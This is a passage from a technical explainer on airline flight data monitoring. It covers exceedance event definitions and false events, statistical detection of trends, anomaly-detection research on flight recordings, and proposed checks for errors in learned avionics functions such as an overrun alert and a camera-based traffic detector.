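A new set of event definitions rarely works well at first. According to the FAA, an airline typically needs three to six months between recording its first data and formally starting its programme, and checking the data tends to take much longer than expected. EOFDM recommends testing each definition on flights where the event is known to have happened, to see how many events it misses. The airline then runs it on a week or a month of ordinary flights to see how many false events it raises, and gradually adds more flights and aircraft types. It can also test the definition on a set of flights that contain no real event but include manoeuvres likely to cause a false one. A small airline may have too few flights to test the definition of a rare event properly.

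A longer minimum duration or a higher limit removes false events but misses more real ones. The time needed to review events also limits how many false ones an airline can accept. In an invented example, an airline makes 10,000 flights a month, a real event of one type happens on 1 flight in 1,000, and the definition wrongly flags 1 in 200. The software then reports 10 real and 50 false events, so only one in six is real. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 10 hours a month. If all 60 definitions in the FAA's list performed like this, the reviews would take 600 hours a month. The real proportion of false events depends on the definitions, the aircraft and the routes, which is why EOFDM wants each airline to measure its own.

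Some false events come from bad recordings, but many come from accurate ones. The FAA gives the example of a sidestep approach, in which the crew starts the approach to one runway and then moves across to land on a parallel one. Because the aircraft has left the first runway's centreline, the recording correctly shows a deviation from the localizer, the radio beam along that centreline. The deviation exceeds the limit even though the manoeuvre is intentional and normal.

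Local procedures can trigger an event on every flight. For example, some airports use steeper glide paths to reduce noise. At 140 knots on a 4.5-degree path, an aircraft descends at about 1,120 feet per minute, so even a correctly flown approach exceeds the descent-rate limit throughout. The UK CAA advises adding a location condition to the event so that it still works everywhere else. It also warns that if a normal procedure keeps triggering an event, the procedure may need review.

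Errors in the definition or its supporting data also produce invalid events. A wrong aircraft weight or an error in a table of reference speeds makes a normal approach look too fast or too slow. EOFDM describes a definition for helicopters that measured the greatest change in pitch while ground speed was 15 knots or less. One aircraft did not record ground speed, and many of its flights appeared to have a pitch rate of zero, which produced a large number of invalid events. The operator corrected the definition by using airspeed instead, with a limit of 40 knots. Time limits can be just as important. A search for fast taxiing in turns of more than 90 degrees has to specify how quickly the heading must change, because almost every aircraft turns that far at some point between the runway and the gate.

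### Event validation

The analyst therefore has to check both that the data are right and that the flight was outside normal operation. The snapshot stored with a high descent rate event might include altitude, airspeed, flap setting and landing gear position, which are often enough to recognise a faulty signal without replaying the flight. Recognising a sidestep takes knowledge of the airport, and sometimes a conversation with the crew. The FAA's sample programme allows seven working days for the initial check, after which the airline permanently removes the data that identify the flight and can no longer ask the pilots.

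EOFDM recommends checking every event of high severity. The UK CAA advises storing all events automatically and marking false ones as invalid instead of deleting them, because the false events show how to improve the event definitions. Invalid events are left out of the statistics.

Validation can find only false events, since an analyst never sees events that the software missed. To find missed events, the UK CAA suggests using pilots' reports. If a pilot describes a hard landing and the software flagged nothing, either the event definition or the data may be wrong.

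### What a definition leaves out

Exceedance detection finds only what someone has defined. EOFDM distinguishes between specialised definitions, such as excessive ground speed over the runway threshold, and broad ones, such as approaching the end of the runway too fast for the distance left. The broad definition would catch an overrun risk caused by late braking, which the specialised one would miss, because it covers the dangerous outcome whatever the cause, though an analyst then has to find the cause. Airlines can use broad definitions to catch some problems that nobody foresaw, but someone still has to think of the outcome, and the aircraft has to record signs of it. EOFDM points out that a near collision with a vehicle on the ground leaves no clear trace in flight data.

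The other weakness is that a threshold turns a continuous risk into a yes or no. In the example, an aircraft could descend at 990 feet per minute from 1,000 feet to 50 feet, which takes almost a minute, without raising an event, while one that reached 1,010 for three seconds would be flagged. The two rates are almost equally dangerous, and the longer descent is arguably worse. More severity levels make the steps smaller but do not remove them. EOFDM also warns that sorting flights by severity can restrict later analysis, and suggests using measurements from every flight for finer work. These routine operational measurements, and machine-learning searches for patterns that nobody has defined, partly address both weaknesses.

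Practitioners still have good reasons to use defined events. An event is easy to explain, because an analyst can tell a pilot which limit the aircraft passed, at what height and for how long. The UK CAA notes that results are much easier to interpret when the limits match the company's procedures. Review also takes little time, because the analyst starts from a snapshot and looks at a few seconds of a few flights.

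Airlines can also compare defined events over time. When a new procedure requires a new definition, EOFDM advises airlines to record the date and reason for the change and to run the new definition on all flights since the procedure took effect, so that the trend isn't broken. Airlines that have kept their raw data can also apply one definition to old and new flights, which shows whether a rise in events came from a change in flying or from the new definition.

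## Fleet statistics and the search for undefined patterns

Fleet statistics show whether an event seen on one flight, such as a crew descending too fast, is becoming more common, and where. Airlines can also use machine learning to look for flights that differ from the rest in ways nobody has defined.

### Event rates

The simplest fleet statistic is the event rate, the number of valid events divided by the number of flights. Analysts break it down by airport, aircraft type or month to look for patterns.

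The FAA's 2004 circular states that aggregate data have proved more valuable than detailed data from a single flight for finding the root causes of systemic problems. A high descent rate on a single flight may result from the crew's technique, a late clearance from air traffic control, a tailwind or the design of the approach. Comparing many flights narrows the possible causes. If every aircraft type descends fast at one airport and normally elsewhere, the cause probably lies in that airport's procedures. If only one type descends fast there, the analyst can look at how its crews prepare for the approach.

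Rates also vary by chance, so an airline has to decide how large a rise deserves attention. Suppose that an event normally occurs on 2 flights in 1,000. The airline then expects 9 events in 4,500 flights, and if the rate doubles it expects 18 in the next 4,500. The actual counts will scatter around these figures. If the events are independent of one another, the probability of exactly *k* events when the airline expects *m* follows the Poisson distribution:

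e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

Adding up these probabilities shows how well different alarm levels would work. The last column is calculated for an airline that watches 60 types of event, about as many as the FAA lists, all with the same normal rate.

| Alarm when the count reaches | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the doubling | False alarms expected across 60 event types |
|---|---|---|---|
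| 12 | 20% | 95% | 12 |
| 15 | 4% | 79% | 2.5 |
| 18 | 0.5% | 53% | 0.3 |

An alarm at 15 is a reasonable compromise for one type of event, but across 60 types it would have analysts investigating two or three false trends in every 4,500 flights. An alarm at 18 nearly eliminates these false trends but misses almost half of all doublings.

Detection is harder in practice than the table suggests. The calculation assumes that the airline knows the normal rate from long experience. If its only baseline is the 9 events in the previous 4,500 flights, even a count of 18 is weak evidence of an increase, because with an unchanged rate, 18 or more of the 27 events would fall in the later period about 6 per cent of the time. Events also cluster, for example in a stormy week, which makes false alarms more frequent.

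An event rate can double without any change in how crews fly if, for example, the airline moves a fifth of its flights to an airport where the event is six times as common. The FAA warns that anyone drawing conclusions from aggregate data needs a detailed understanding of the airline's routes, aircraft, procedures and measurement criteria.

An airline may want to find exactly this kind of change in a learned function. In the invented example of the overrun alert, new winter destinations raised the error rate from 1.4 to 2.9 per 1,000 landings, which is also roughly double. A fleet of 15 aircraft that each make five flights a day completes 4,500 flights in two months, so the airline could detect the problem from event rates within a season if it could recognise each error as an event.

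The same test needs far more flights when events are rarer. For an event that occurs twice in 100,000 flights, it needs 450,000 flights before the change and as many after it. Few airlines have that many, which is one reason to pool data. *Multiple Kernel Learning for Heterogeneous Anomaly Detection* (Das, Matthews and colleagues, 2010) describes an archive that NASA set up in 2007 for this purpose. By 2010 it covered more than two million flights by over ten American carriers. For legal and commercial reasons, each carrier kept its own anonymised data, so the analysis had to work without combining the data in one place.

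### Routine operational measurements

A routine operational measurement is a value taken at the same point in every flight, including the flights that stayed within limits, which an event count ignores. One FAA example is the highest airspeed on each final approach. The software reports the minimum, maximum and average for the fleet, and the distribution shows what is normal.

Averaging measurements can reveal a general change much sooner than counting events. Suppose software records each aircraft's descent rate at 500 feet above the runway, and the values are normally distributed with a mean of 740 feet per minute and a standard deviation of 90. If an event is a descent rate above 1,000 feet per minute, which is 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, about 2 flights in 1,000 produce one. If all crews start to descend 20 feet per minute faster, almost 4 in 1,000 do. An analyst needs 4,500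 flights for a 79 per cent chance of noticing this change by counting events, but only about 130 for the same chance by averaging the measurements, with the same risk of a false alarm.

A change that affects only a few flights is hard to detect in an average. Suppose instead that 2 extra flights in every 1,000 descend at 1,200 feet per minute and the rest are unchanged. The event rate doubles again, but the average rises by less than 1 foot per minute, which is within its sampling error even over 4,500 flights. Airlines therefore need both event rates and averages.

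Measurements also allow comparisons between small groups. If the airline spreads its 4,500 flights evenly over 36 airports, each airport has 125 flights and an expected 0.25 events, which is too few to compare airports. But the average descent rate at each airport has a standard error of only about 8 feet per minute.

This method would suit a learned overrun alert well. At a fixed height on every approach, the airline could record how much runway the function predicts will remain when the aircraft stops. Because alerts are rare, a change after a software update would show up in the average prediction long before it showed up in the number of alerts. The analyst would then have to find out whether the change came from the function or from how the aircraft were being flown.

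### How software finds unusual flights

With measurements, someone still has to decide which quantity to examine. Anomaly detection relaxes this requirement by comparing whole flights or phases of flight with one another.

The software first converts each flight into a form that it can compare with others. An approach might become a list of the height, speed and engine power at each of the last 100 seconds before touchdown, 300 numbers in all, or one point in a 300-dimensional space. The software usually standardises each number by subtracting the fleet's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise height, which varies by hundreds of feet, would outweigh speed, which varies by tens of knots. It then measures how far each flight lies from others or how many others lie nearby, ranks the flights from most to least unusual, and sends the most unusual to experts. The main methods differ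 in what they compare and in what they treat as normal.

NASA's multiple-kernel method, which Das and colleagues presented in 2010, accounts for the order of cockpit actions. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two flights, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. For switches and autopilot modes, the method writes each flight as a sequence of changes and finds the longest series that occurs in both flights in the same order, ignoring any other changes in between. The similarity is the length of that series divided by the square root of the product of the two sequences' lengths. Suppose one crew selects flaps 1, flaps 2, landing gear, flaps 3 and full flaps, while another makes the same changes but lowers the gear just before selecting flaps 2. Four changes match in order, so the similarity is 4/√(5 × 5), or 0.8.

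For quantities such as speed, the method averages each parameter over short time windows, replaces each average with a letter representing a range of values, and compares the letters in the same way. The overall similarity is the mean of the two results. An algorithm called a one-class support vector machine then draws a boundary that separates most flights from the rest, and the flights farthest beyond it rank as the most unusual.

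This boundary treats normal flying as a single group. Li (2013), working with John Hansman at MIT, allowed for several groups in *Anomaly Detection in Airline Routine Operations Using Flight Data Recorder Data*. Her software lines up approaches at touchdown and looks for clusters, or dense groups of similar flights. A flight belongs to a cluster if enough others are within a set radius of it, and flights that belong to no cluster are outliers. A second version compares individual moments instead of whole approaches, which makes it more sensitive to brief deviations.

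Both versions have to process all the data again when new flights arrive. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Clustering Method for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data*, avoided this by describing normal flying with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters:

*p*(*x*) = Σ *wᵢ* × *g*(*x*; *μᵢ*, *Σᵢ*)

Here *x* is a flight, *wᵢ* is the share of flights in cluster *i*, and *g* is a multidimensional bell curve with centre *μᵢ* and spread *Σᵢ*. The software flags a flight if log *p*(*x*) is below a limit. With each new batch of flights, it adjusts the shares, centres and spreads, and checks whether the old and new outliers together form a new cluster. In a test on Boeing 777 take-offs, an update took about 1.2 per cent of the time needed to rebuild the model from scratch. When the researchers withheld nearly all the flights in one cluster and then added them back in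 five batches, the software detected the new cluster. They recommend rebuilding the model once there are about as many new flights as original ones.

In 2019, Oehling and Barry, in *Using machine learning methods in airline flight data monitoring*, applied a method called Local Outlier Probability at the scale of a large airline. They described each landing approach by the aircraft's distance from the centreline, height, airspeed, angle to the runway, flight path angle and acceleration at ten points, from ten nautical miles to one mile before the runway. Because these quantities are relative to the runway or common to all aircraft, the researchers could compare approaches by six fleets to 895 runways.

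The method compares the density of flights around one approach with the density around its neighbours, and gives each approach a score between 0 and 1. This comparison matters when some kinds of approach are common and others rare. An approach slightly apart from a tight group of near-identical flights may be odd, while the same gap would be normal within a loose group. The calculation took 100 hours on a single processor for three years of flights.

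Other researchers have modelled how a flight develops over time. *Semi-Markov Switching Vector Autoregressive Model-based Anomaly Detection in Aviation Systems* (2016) treats a flight as a series of phases, each with its own dynamics, and looks for data that differ from the model's predictions. The model can handle flights of different lengths and data that combine switch settings with continuous values.

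*Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation* (2026) uses a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Such a network learns to reconstruct common patterns well, so a large error suggests an unusual flight. The researchers used final-approach data with labelled flap, path and speed anomalies, but withheld the labels during training. Such labels let researchers measure how many known anomalies a network finds, but experts must review its other outliers to determine how many would interest a safety office.

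### What the searches found

In *Comparison of Algorithms for Anomaly Detection in Flight Recorder Data* (2012), Das, Li and colleagues ran the multiple-kernel method, Li's clustering of whole approaches and an airline's own exceedance software on the same landings at one European airport. The table lists their results with those of the other studies that used airline data. Only Oehling and Barry had every outlier reviewed.

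| Study | Flights | Outliers | What exceedance detection had missed | Share that experts thought relevant to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues, 2012 | 25,519 landings | 203 (multiple-kernel) and 277 (clustering) at the 1% setting | Examples include a high-energy approach with only minor exceedances | Not measured; experts discussed selected flights |
| Li | 10,528 approaches | 88 at the 0.5% setting | Unknown; the data included no exceedance results | Not measured; four pilots rated 16 selected flights |
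| Zhao and colleagues | 10,674 take-offs | 14 at the 0.1% setting | Not compared | Not measured |
| Oehling and Barry | 1,097,943 approaches | 134 with a score of at least 0.99 | 17 relevant flights | 22 of 134, or 16% |

Many of the useful finds were flights that combined several moderate deviations. In the 2012 comparison, one crew first flew too slowly, then added power and lowered the nose, and the airspeed became high and unstable. An expert thought that the crew should ideally have gone around and that the same approach to a shorter runway could lead to an overrun. The exceedance software had recorded five events, all at the lowest level. Oehling and Barry found two similar Airbus A320 approaches, one with two medium-severity events and the other with five. The airline reviewed only high-severity events, so nobody had looked at them. Review pilots later gave both approaches the second-highest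 rating of any in the study.

The exceedance software had flagged something in these cases, and a simple rule that adds up lesser events might have caught them too. Manoeuvres that no event definition covered are better evidence for anomaly detection. Oehling and Barry's method found three aircraft that had flown a full circle on final approach, one of them at very low altitude, and three that had made an avoidance manoeuvre. Neither the airline nor its software supplier had thought to define an event for the circles.

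The multiple-kernel method found unusual uses of automation. One crew landed automatically in fog, with visibility of 0.1 miles, using only one autopilot. Procedures require two so that the landing can continue if one fails. The exceedance software had also flagged this flight, but for low speed at touchdown and a questionable flap setting.

Anomaly detection adds to exceedance detection but cannot replace it. In the 2012 comparison, 729 flights had at least one exceedance of the highest severity. The clustering method found 220 of these flights when it flagged the most unusual tenth of all flights. A random sample of the same size would have included about 73. The multiple-kernel method found 86, barely more than the 71 expected by chance. Li's second version, which compares individual moments, found about 70 per cent of these flights at the same setting.

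One reason is that comparing whole flights dilutes a brief or isolated deviation. Suppose, to simplify, that each approach has 60 independent, standardised values and the software ranks approaches by the sum of their squares. An ordinary approach scores about 60. An approach with one value five standard deviations from the mean scores about 25 + 59 = 84, which roughly 2 per cent of ordinary approaches exceed by chance. An approach with every value 1.5 standard deviations from the mean scores 135, which almost no ordinary approach reaches. The method therefore flags an approach that deviates moderately throughout but misses one with a single large deviation, for which an exceedance limit works well.

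Analysts don't have to define a pattern in advance, but their choice of data also limits what they can find. In 2012, neither method found a landing that the exceedance software had flagged for a high pitch rate and a risk of a tail strike, partly because pitch rate was not among the chosen parameters. Oehling and Barry's 60 values describe the aircraft's path and energy, so they could not directly reveal a wrong autopilot mode.

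### Unusual flights and unsafe flights

The main objection to these methods is that an unusual flight is not necessarily unsafe. NASA's researchers acknowledged in 2010 that a pilot who departs from the usual sequence of actions may still have flown safely.

Li's review shows that an outlier can be harmless. All four pilots considered one flagged approach normal. The crew had flown by hand in cold weather, and the software had reacted to the high air pressure. The pilots also considered another approach, flown in strong wind, normal, and one of them praised its technique for saving fuel and reducing noise. But all four saw a hazard in an approach where the aircraft was descending at almost 4,000 feet per minute at 3,000 feet.

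Recording errors add more false leads. In 27 of Oehling and Barry's 134 outliers, a recording error had made the direction of flight briefly drop to zero. Three of the 14 take-offs that Zhao and colleagues flagged had implausible angles of attack, probably because of a sensor or recording fault. An airline interested only in its crews would filter these flights out, but one that monitors a learned function would want to see them, because the function may have received the same faulty values.

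Unsafe practices can also be common. Das and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that a mistake is no longer unusual if enough pilots make it. Their example was holding the nose up too long after the main wheels touch down, which risks a hard landing on the nosewheel. In the Boeing 777 data, an airline expert examined what the normal clusters had in common and noticed a possible problem in two of the three, where crews tended to raise the nose in two stages at take-off. A search for outliers would never have found this, because the method defined most crews who flew that way as normal.

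This weakness is more serious for learned functions than for crews. Pilots differ, so a bad habit usually starts with a few of them and stands out for a while, but every aircraft with the same version of a fixed model makes the same error in the same conditions. If a learned overrun alert underestimates the stopping distance on all wet runways, its outputs on those runways will form a cluster rather than stand out as outliers. Incremental clustering could hide the error further by treating the new pattern as normal flying, unless someone reviews each new cluster as well as the outliers.

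Harmless outliers are tolerable because the software only has to decide which flights experts should look at. Oehling and Barry note that airlines already employ reviewers to check exceedance events by hand, so it matters less that a ranking method cannot explain its choices. In their study, the method found 134 outliers in three years of flying, which added less than one review a week to the roughly eight a day from the exceedance system. Of these outliers, 16 per cent proved relevant, or 21 per cent if the 27 recording errors are excluded. That is not far below the exceedance system's 23 per cent, which the airline had reached after 15 years of tuning.

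The workload was small because the researchers set a very high threshold, which only about 1 approach in 8,200 met. Selecting every approach that scored 0.8 or more would have flagged 1 per cent of the total, or about 11,000, more than all the exceedance events the airline reviewed in the same period. Nobody knows how many unsafe flights scored below the researchers' threshold. To find out, pilots would have to review tens or hundreds of thousands of mostly uneventful flights.

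Expert judgement is also less consistent than the percentages suggest. Li measured agreement among her four pilots on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none beyond chance. Their agreement on whether a flight represented a hazard was 0.38 for flights that both of her methods had flagged, and only 0.10 for those that the moment-by-moment version alone had flagged. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because each pilot saw a given flight in a different display format. Oehling and Barry's airline had at least two pilots review many of its events, but the researchers knew of no study of how consistently such reviewers judge.

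A confirmed outlier is most useful when it leads to a new definition. *Discovering Anomalous Aviation Safety Events using Scalable Data Mining Algorithms*, by Matthews, Das and colleagues, describes a NASA process in which experts confirm an anomaly and software then searches the archive for flights with the same signature to find out how often it has happened. The computing is practical at this scale, since the multiple-kernel search alone processed 940,000 flights in 12.5 hours on a distributed system. For the low circle on final approach, an airline could search for any aircraft that turns through 360 degrees below a set height, count the cases at each airport and track the rate from then on.

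## Detecting wrong outputs in recorded flights

An analyst can compare a recorded bank angle of 50 degrees with a limit, but a learned function's output has no such limit. When a traffic detector reports an empty sky, the recorded output is the same whether the sky was empty or the detector missed a glider. To tell which happened, the analyst needs to know where every aircraft in view was, and the recording may not contain that information.

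Before approval, developers solve this problem by having people label the test images, but that is impractical in service. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) note in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* that Tesla's cars collect over 100 times as many images in a day as there were in the largest image dataset of the time. An analyst therefore has to look for indirect signs of error. The table shows four kinds of event that an airline could define; the limits are invented.

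| Sign of an error | Runway overrun alert | Camera-based traffic detector | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is implausible in itself | Predicted stopping point jumps 200 m in a second while speed and braking change smoothly | An object vanishes and reappears within half a second | Researchers check road video this way |
| An independent source disagrees | A physics-based calculation gives a stopping distance 15% longer | Another aircraft broadcasts its position in view of the camera, but the camera reports nothing | Airlines compare duplicate sensors |
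| Later events refute the output | The aircraft takes longer to slow down than predicted | The first detection comes when the object is already close | Airlines compare predicted and measured take-off acceleration |
| The crew overrides or ignores the output | No go-around or extra braking follows an alert | No turn follows an alert | Airlines time responses to terrain and collision warnings |

The rules for the two learned functions are proposals, because neither function has a publicly reported approval. Each rule would also need a minimum duration and severity levels, as existing event rules do.

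### Outputs that are implausible in themselves

A real aircraft cannot disappear for a tenth of a second, so a track with such a gap probably contains an error. Kang and colleagues wrote a check for the same fault in road video. It flags a car that a network detects in one image, misses in the next and detects again in the third. They call such checks model assertions. A model assertion is a short program that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score, where zero means that nothing looks wrong.

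Researchers tried assertions on television news, driving, video analysis and heart recordings. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code, and 88 to 100 per cent of the cases flagged were real errors. Some of these errors had confidence scores in the top tenth, so a search for uncertain outputs would have missed them. The percentages do not show how many errors the assertions missed.

For the traffic detector, a rule could flag any object that the network detects in at least five images, misses in up to the next 15 and then detects again where the object's motion would have taken it. The rule needs the network's raw output for every image, because filtering may fill in the missed detections. An object passing behind thin cloud would cause a false event, which the analyst could recognise from saved images.

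Software can also learn from data what is plausible. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a method by Chen and colleagues that learns the normal size of detected objects in each part of the image. This should work better on roads than in the air, because a car low in the image is usually close and so looks large, while an aircraft can appear at almost any distance in any part of the sky.

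Physics limits how quickly an aircraft can stop, so an analyst can reject some of the overrun alert's predictions using only the prediction and the aircraft's speed. For example, a predicted roll of 400 metres from 70 metres per second implies a deceleration of 70²/(2 × 400), or 6.1 metres per second squared. This is three times the value in the earlier example and too high to be plausible.

Checking these rules takes little computing. The monitoring software that Schwenger describes processes one set of values in 1.5 microseconds, so once the network's outputs are available, checking them for all 216,000 images from a two-hour flight would take about a third of a second.

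None of these checks catches a steady error. If the network never detects a glider, there is no track to flicker. If an overrun alert's predictions are 20 per cent too optimistic on every wet runway, they still change smoothly. A false detection can also look convincing. *A Novel Technique for Rejecting Non-Aircraft Artefacts* (2019) tested detection rules on 15 staged near-collision encounters between a camera-carrying ScanEagle drone and a Cessna 172. In one encounter, cloud produced a peak in the detection signal just after image 100, but the Cessna was visible only from image 680 to image 800. The researchers could identify the peak as false because they knew when the Cessna was in view.

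### Disagreement with an independent source

Airlines already use this method to find faulty sensors. EASA's *Guidance for the Implementation of Flight Data Monitoring Precursors* (2022), a collection of event definitions from European operators, includes one for the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. One operator flags a flight if two sensors differ by 0.8 degrees for 10 seconds, a check that works without knowing the true angle. Limiting the check to bank angles below 15 degrees can prevent false events.

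A disagreement shows that at least one source is wrong, but not which one. The same is true of an equivalent check that Kang and colleagues wrote for self-driving cars, which compares the objects found by a camera with those found by lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

For the traffic detector, the second source could be ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own position, usually through their transponder. Daedalean's detector already takes in ADS-B and FLARM, a collision-warning system common in gliders, according to the company's chief executive in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025). The recording would have to keep the camera's detections separate from the combined traffic data. Otherwise, an aircraft that the camera missed would still appear in the output, which would hide the miss.

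A simple rule, again with invented limits, could be:

```
for each aircraft that broadcasts its position:
    calculate its distance and direction from the camera
    if it stays within 2 km and in the camera's view for 10 seconds:
        count one encounter
        if the camera reports nothing within 5 degrees of it:
            count one miss
```

The 5-degree tolerance allows for timing errors. An aircraft 1 km away, crossing at 60 metres per second, moves 3.4 degrees in one second. A wider tolerance would avoid more false misses but might match a bird to the aircraft's position.

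Suppose this rule finds 400 encounters with transponder-equipped aircraft, 12 of which are misses. The miss rate is 3 per cent, and if the encounters are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 5.2 per cent. The 400 encounters cannot include aircraft without transponders, so the check measures performance only on the traffic for which pilots need the camera least.

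The 3 per cent might not even be a good guess for other traffic. *AVOIDDS* (2023) tested a detector on simulated images and reported its recall, the share of aircraft that it found. Recall was 90.7 per cent overall but 98.8 per cent for Boeing 737-800s, so the overall miss rate was almost eight times the rate for that type. Recall was also higher under high cirrus (93.0 per cent) than under stratus (84.6 per cent). These are rates for single images, and a detector has many chances to find an aircraft during an encounter, but they show that a miss rate depends strongly on the mix of traffic and weather.

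The effect on the overall miss rate can be large. If a quarter of all encounters involve aircraft without transponders, and the detector misses a share *m* of these, the overall rate is:

0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × *m*

It could be from 2.25 per cent, if the detector misses none of them, to 27.25 per cent, if the detector misses them all. Recording another 4,000 transponder encounters would make the 3 per cent estimate more precise but leave *m* unknown.

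Transponder data also cannot establish that a camera detection is false. A detection with no matching transponder could be a glider or a cloud, and only the image can show which. An alternative model in *AVOIDDS* raised recall to 92.8 per cent, but 11.6 per cent of its detections were false, compared with 0.3 per cent for the original. A developer who replaced one model with the other and counted only missed transponder traffic would see the improvement but not the increase in false detections.

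Engineers could measure *m* by flying a glider with a position logger past the camera, but staged flights are expensive. Even if the detector missed none of 15 such encounters, the number in the ScanEagle trial, engineers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate was below about 18 per cent. People could instead label images saved at random. If one image in 1,000 contained a glider, they would have to label about 400,000 images to find 400 examples, and collecting those images at one a minute would take about 6,700 flight hours.

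For the overrun alert, the independent source could be a conventional stopping calculation, run on the ground with the recorded speed, wind and flap setting. The two methods must not share their weakest input, because if both use the same outdated report of a dry runway, their results will agree but be wrong.

### Later events that refute the output

The overrun alert's forecast can soon be checked against the actual landing. Airlines already make a similar comparison for take-offs. One method in EASA's collection uses a regression formula to predict an aircraft's acceleration at 80 knots from its weight, flap setting, engine power, and the air pressure and temperature. The software flags a flight if the measured acceleration differs too much from the prediction. In a sample of five flights from one operator, the predictions were within 0.003 g of the measured values, which ranged from 0.26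 to 0.39 g.

The operator compares the prediction with the aircraft's behaviour to look for problems with the aircraft. An analyst monitoring a learned function would make the same comparison to look for problems with the prediction. In both cases a faulty input can cause a mismatch, so the analyst has to check the sensors before concluding that the model is wrong.

The stopping point is often missing from the recording because most aircraft turn off the runway while still rolling. The European operators therefore measure the distance from touchdown to 80 knots, by adding up ground speed over time, and exclude aircraft that leave on a high-speed taxiway. For an aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second and slows by 2 metres per second squared, this distance is 802 of the 1,225 metres needed to stop. An analyst could compare the measured distance with the function's prediction if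 the recording included the braking that the function had assumed.

When a crew acts on an alert, the recording may no longer show whether the alert was correct. Suppose the same aircraft touches down with 1,150 metres of runway left. The function predicts a roll of 1,225 metres with normal braking and raises an alert. The crew brakes harder, at 2.5 metres per second squared, and stops after 980 metres, 170 metres before the end of the runway. The function may have been right, in which case normal braking would have taken the aircraft 75 metres past the end. Or it may have underestimated the runway's grip, and normal braking would have been enough. The recording cannot show which, because the crew did not brake normally. If the alert comes before touchdown and the crew goes around, there is no landing to compare with the prediction.

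If neither brake pressure nor reverse thrust changed after the alert, the analyst can still check the prediction against the outcome. If brake pressure rose, the analyst has to estimate how the aircraft would have slowed at the lower pressure. That estimate depends on the runway's grip, which is the quantity in doubt.

Hospitals face the same problem with software that warns of septic shock, an example given by Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. If doctors respond with antibiotics and the patient recovers, the warning looks false. Monitoring only patients who received no extra treatment avoids this, but these are mostly low-risk patients, so relying on a simple error rate can cause false alarms about the software's performance or delay the detection of a real decline.

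The researchers, some of whom work for the US Food and Drug Administration, showed that monitoring untreated patients can still be valid if analysts compare outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk. This works if, among these patients, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The equivalent condition in aviation is that crews with the same predicted margin don't brake harder specifically on runways that are more slippery than the function assumed, but a crew that sees standing water will brake harder.

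A weaker condition allows such choices if the bias they cause stays constant over time:

E[*Y*₀ | *q*] − E[*Y*₀ | *q*, no intervention] = *h*(*q*)

Here *Y*₀ is the outcome without intervention, *q* is the prediction, and E is an average. The bias *h*(*q*) may differ between predictions but must not change over time. Suppose that landings with normal braking are on average 40 metres shorter than predicted, because crews brake hard on the worst runways. After a software update, they are only 10 metres shorter. If the bias has stayed the same, it cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other, and the function's predictions have become 30 metres more optimistic.

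The bias may change over time, because crews can come to trust an alert more or less with experience. If crews respond to every alert, the recordings contain no unaltered landings with an alert, and the analyst can test only predictions with comfortable margins. The check is therefore much better at finding overly optimistic predictions, which are the more dangerous error, than at finding false alerts. When the function wrongly predicts a safe stop, no alert changes the crew's behaviour, and the recording shows the aircraft using more runway than predicted.

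Feng and colleagues tested their method on a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a version of the calculator that was not retrained. A continually retrained version remained accurate. An aircraft function that is not retrained resembles the first version.

Later images can similarly expose the traffic detector's errors. If the network first detects a glider at 500 metres and the two aircraft are closing at 100 metres per second, the glider was 1 km away five seconds earlier. At 30 images a second, the network may have missed it in 150 images. The glider needs no transponder, so this check can find missed detections of some aircraft that are absent from ADS-B data. The check still misses any aircraft that the network never detects, and an aircraft emerging from cloud would look like a late detection.

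### Crews who override or ignore an alert

Airlines already measure how crews respond to collision warnings. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) uses other aircraft's transponder signals to tell pilots when to climb or descend. According to IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), pilots are expected to start a 0.25 g manoeuvre within 5 seconds of a first instruction. EASA's collection suggests a typical reaction time of 3 seconds and recording an event if the autopilot is still engaged after 10 seconds. A rule for the overrun alert could check for a go-around, harder braking or more reverse thrust within a few seconds.

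When a crew ignores an alert, that is weak evidence that the alert was wrong. IATA describes a study by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, of 1,176 TCAS instructions over one year. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* reports that crews followed only 38 per cent correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in response to 34 per cent. These figures measure the crews' behaviour and depend on how strictly analysts grade it. EUROCONTROL also used a second method that credits a pilot who is changing from a climb to a descent but has not yet reached the required rate.

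Crews may also have good reason not to react. *À la Mode* (Darby, 2012) describes an analysis of terrain warnings by Yasuo Ishihara of Honeywell, which makes the warning system. Ishihara noted that many warnings might have occurred in daylight and clear weather, when procedures did not require a response. He could not separate these cases because the data did not include the date, time or weather. IATA (2022) reports that some operators instruct crews to dismiss certain terrain warnings, and it identifies a habit of ignoring warnings as a risk.

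The recording may not show that a pilot responded correctly to an alert from the traffic detector. A pilot who looks up, sees that the glider is well clear and flies on produces the same recording as one who ignores the alert. A button for reporting false alerts would help, but only when the pilot has time to press it.

A sudden reaction without an alert may be more useful, because it can point to a missed warning. A similar event in EASA's collection flags a rapid increase in engine power, from below 70 to above 90 per cent, as a possible reaction to lost thrust. For the overrun alert, an analyst could look for maximum braking late in the landing roll without an alert. Some crews brake hard to reach a runway exit, so each case would need review.

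### What airlines learn from false terrain and collision warnings

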